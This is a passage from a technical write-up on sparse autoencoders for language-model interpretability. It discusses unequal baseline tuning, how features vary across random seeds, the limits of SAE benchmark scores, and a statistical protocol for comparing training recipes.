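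They also tuned their GPT-2 baselines unequally. For ReLU SAEs they tried four learning rates up to 4 × 10⁻⁴ and trained for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. For Gated SAEs they tried three rates up to 10⁻⁴ and trained for six passes. They found TopK better than ReLU and comparable to Gated at 32,768 features. If the best learning rate for Gated SAEs was above 10⁻⁴, that comparison understates their performance. Dead features don't explain TopK's lead over ReLU, because the baselines had about as few as the TopK SAEs, or fewer.

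In its June 2024 replication, Anthropic constrained the decoder norm on TopK SAEs but not on Gated SAEs. It also spent less effort optimising these two designs than its standard SAE, and it didn't add the auxiliary loss for dead features to TopK. The lighter tuning and the missing loss probably put the newer designs at a disadvantage, which strengthens the finding that both beat the standard SAE.

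The same replication shows that a matched L0 guarantees little. The last two columns count the features that fire on more than 1% and more than 0.1% of tokens.

| SAE | L0 | Above 1% | Above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

L0 is the sum of the features' firing rates. In the standard SAE, the 13 most frequent features can contribute at most 13 to L0, and the next 347 at most 3.5. So at least 21.5 of the 38 features active on an average token, or 57%, must be ones that fire on fewer than one token in a thousand. The Gated SAE has almost the same L0 but about 14 times as many features above that rate, so two SAEs with equal L0 can have quite different distributions of firing rates.

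SAEs within a single released collection can also differ in how they were trained. In the first Gemma Scope release, SAEs with about 16,000 features were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Comparing SAEs across the full range of widths therefore also compares different training lengths. Lieberum and colleagues add that trainers running at different speeds did not always process the same data or process it in the same order.

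Training every SAE on the same number of tokens can still make a comparison unfair. The SAELens developers find that DeepMind's version of JumpReLU needs many tokens to work well, ideally 2 billion or more. A benchmark that trains each architecture on 500 million tokens, as *SAEBench* does, could rank that version below an architecture that learns faster but is no better after longer training.

### How much changes with the seed alone

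A researcher needs to know how much two runs of the same recipe differ before attributing a difference in features to the recipe. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and varied only the initial weights.

They counted shared features much as Jedryszek and Crook did. A feature counted as shared if the one-to-one pairings by encoder and by decoder matched it to the same feature, with both cosine similarities at least 0.7. Only 42% of features qualified, and 30% did for SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

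Comparing an SAE with more runs adds fewer feature matches than one might expect. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have no match. Some features must therefore recur much more reliably than others.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this reliability feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of GPT-2, again with the same data in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. The average feature recurred in about 75% of runs. They call a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

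The figures of 42% and 75% are not directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to match and used a different model, site and dictionary size. One-to-one pairing explains little of the gap, since both studies found it gave nearly the same matches as picking each feature's nearest neighbour.

Stability also depends strongly on the type of SAE. The next table includes HierarchicalTopK, a variant that trains one SAE to work at several values of k.

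| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Raising k from 32 to 80, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, lowers the stable share by 12 percentage points. A team comparing two recipes at different L0 could easily mistake such a drop for an effect of the recipe. The ReLU SAEs are the most stable but explain the least variance, so stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a recipe. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between seeds for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK, and less overlap for larger k and wider dictionaries.

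Longer training increases agreement but does not make it complete. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Earlier work reported more consistent results across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to the random seed, based on two seeds. The seed changed both the data sample and the initial weights, which should make agreement harder. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier reports of more than 90% feature sharing on GPT-2 came from smaller SAEs that used ReLU instead of TopK. Runs can also have similar overall loss and sparsity even when their individual features differ.

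Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that fail to recur across seeds lie mostly in the same lower-dimensional part of activation space, so they are not random noise. They reproduced this in synthetic data with 32 dimensions, where 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Features in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 recurred in nearly all of them. When so many features share two dimensions, several different sets of directions can reconstruct the data about equally well, and the seed influences which set the SAE learns.

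Unstable features also matter less in that study. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Deleting unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than deleting stable ones, although four times as many unstable features were deleted to allow for their lower firing rate. This may not hold where PC1 dominates, because Delisle and Tan found that the most important features there often recurred least.

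### How far to trust the scores

Benchmark scores offer a way to compare recipes when features vary so much between seeds, but Lieberum and colleagues caution that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Several published results support this caution.

A score can look good because its baseline is weak. One common measure is how much of the language model's loss is recovered when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, compared with replacing the activation by zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE scores 98.2% on this measure, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

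Better reconstruction at a given L0 is not enough to show that one recipe is better than another. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, by giving each activation its own direction. Such an SAE would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

A high automated interpretability score doesn't show that a recipe has found something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Language-model judges could still explain many of the features well enough to predict when they fired, although the stable share fell sharply.

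*SAEBench* also misses some differences of interest. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features that recurred most often across many runs, used them to initialise a new SAE, and trained it briefly. Its features were much more reproducible than those of an ordinary TopK SAE, but its benchmark scores were about the same.

Human ratings can detect only large differences between SAEs. In its June 2024 replication, Anthropic rated 100 features on two five-point scales without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference between the runs. If four SAEs contributed 25 features each and ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of 0.28, so a real difference of 0.25 points would usually go unnoticed. Anthropic also warns that its error bars are probably too narrow, because a few unintelligible features can change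 an average a lot.

An evaluation in one setting can lead a team to abandon a method that it later adopts, as happened with the tanh penalty. Anthropic tried the penalty in early 2024 and abandoned it because the features seemed harder to interpret, although it improved the trade-off between L0 and squared error. By June, Anthropic had found that SAEs without shrinkage tend to have more features that fire often, and that those features could be interpretable when L0 was low. It concluded that the tanh penalty might have been less harmful than it had thought. By January 2025, the penalty was part of its standard recipe.

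### A protocol for comparing two recipes

The following steps separate the effect of a recipe from the effects of units, sparsity, tuning and seeds.

1. **Convert both SAEs to raw units** and evaluate them on the same tokens. Scaling by a single constant leaves the cosine similarity between decoder columns unchanged, but whitening changes it. Columns trained on whitened data have to be mapped back before matching.
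2. **Match L0.** Train each recipe at three or four values of λ or k and interpolate, as Gao and colleagues do with both axes on a logarithmic scale. Plot the firing rates too, since SAEs with the same L0 can have very different distributions.
3. **Retune λ and the learning rate for each recipe**, with the same number of trials. If the best value is at the edge of the range, extend the range.
4. **Change one setting at a time.** If two settings probably interact, train all four combinations.
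5. **Train at least four SAEs per recipe**, all from different seeds.
6. **Report the sharing rate between recipes next to the rate between seeds.** Give the matching rule and the number of live features, because a recipe that leaves many features dead can raise the percentage without adding any shared features.

For the last step, let S_AA be the average sharing rate between SAEs trained with recipe A, S_BB the same for recipe B, and S_AB the average between an SAE from A and one from B. The quantity of interest is

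G = (S_AA + S_BB)/2 − S_AB

Suppose S_AA and S_BB are both 75%. If S_AB is 74%, switching recipes changes the features only slightly more than switching seeds does. If S_AB is 60%, the recipe has an effect beyond that of the seed. If a paper reported only the 60%, readers couldn't tell whether the recipe or the seed caused the difference in features.

S_AB needs to be measured in both directions and averaged. If one SAE has twice as many features as another, most of the smaller SAE's features may have matches in the larger one, while at least half of the larger SAE's features have none.

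Using four seeds per recipe, rather than three, lowers the chance of mistaking seed variation for an effect of the recipe. Eight SAEs, four from each recipe, can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. If the recipe had no effect, the division by recipe would give the largest G one time in 35, or 2.9%. With three SAEs per recipe there are only ten divisions, so even the clearest possible result would occur by chance 10% of the time.

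For measuring S_AB, the seeds should differ between recipes as well as within them. Two SAEs of the same width that start from the same random columns may match partly for that reason, which would raise S_AB and hide a real effect. Using the same seeds in both recipes does help when comparing losses, because it removes some of the noise. With four independent seeds per recipe, a difference in average loss or benchmark score must be at least about 1.7 times the standard deviation between seeds to be significant at the 5% level.

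A low S_AB doesn't necessarily mean that the two SAEs capture different information. They may span the same region of activation space with different directions, as SAEs trained with different seeds do. One way to check is to find the main directions spanned by one SAE's unmatched columns and measure how much of the other's unmatched columns they account for. Gerasimov and colleagues used this method to compare seeds. The result should also be compared with a baseline from pairs of SAEs trained with the same recipe.

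### The missing test for norm settings

The published experiments on norm settings do not make this comparison. Gao and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with and without decoder normalisation, but reported only the squared error. Naihin and Stambler reported variance explained and dead features. Jedryszek and Crook measured feature sharing between seeds, but they changed the norm rule and the initialisation together and used a plain L1 penalty when the decoder columns were unconstrained.

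The seed studies don't test whether unit-norm decoder columns and a norm-weighted penalty lead to different features. Gerasimov and colleagues normalised the decoder columns during training in all their SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung measured agreement between seeds in SAEs trained with a norm-weighted penalty, but had no unit-norm version for comparison. A direct test therefore still appears to be missing.

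Such a test would take fairly little compute. Tuning the two methods over three learning rates and three values of λ takes 18 runs, and training each method with four seeds adds eight more. The total of 26 runs is about a quarter as many as Gerasimov and colleagues trained for their main experiment on GPT-2.
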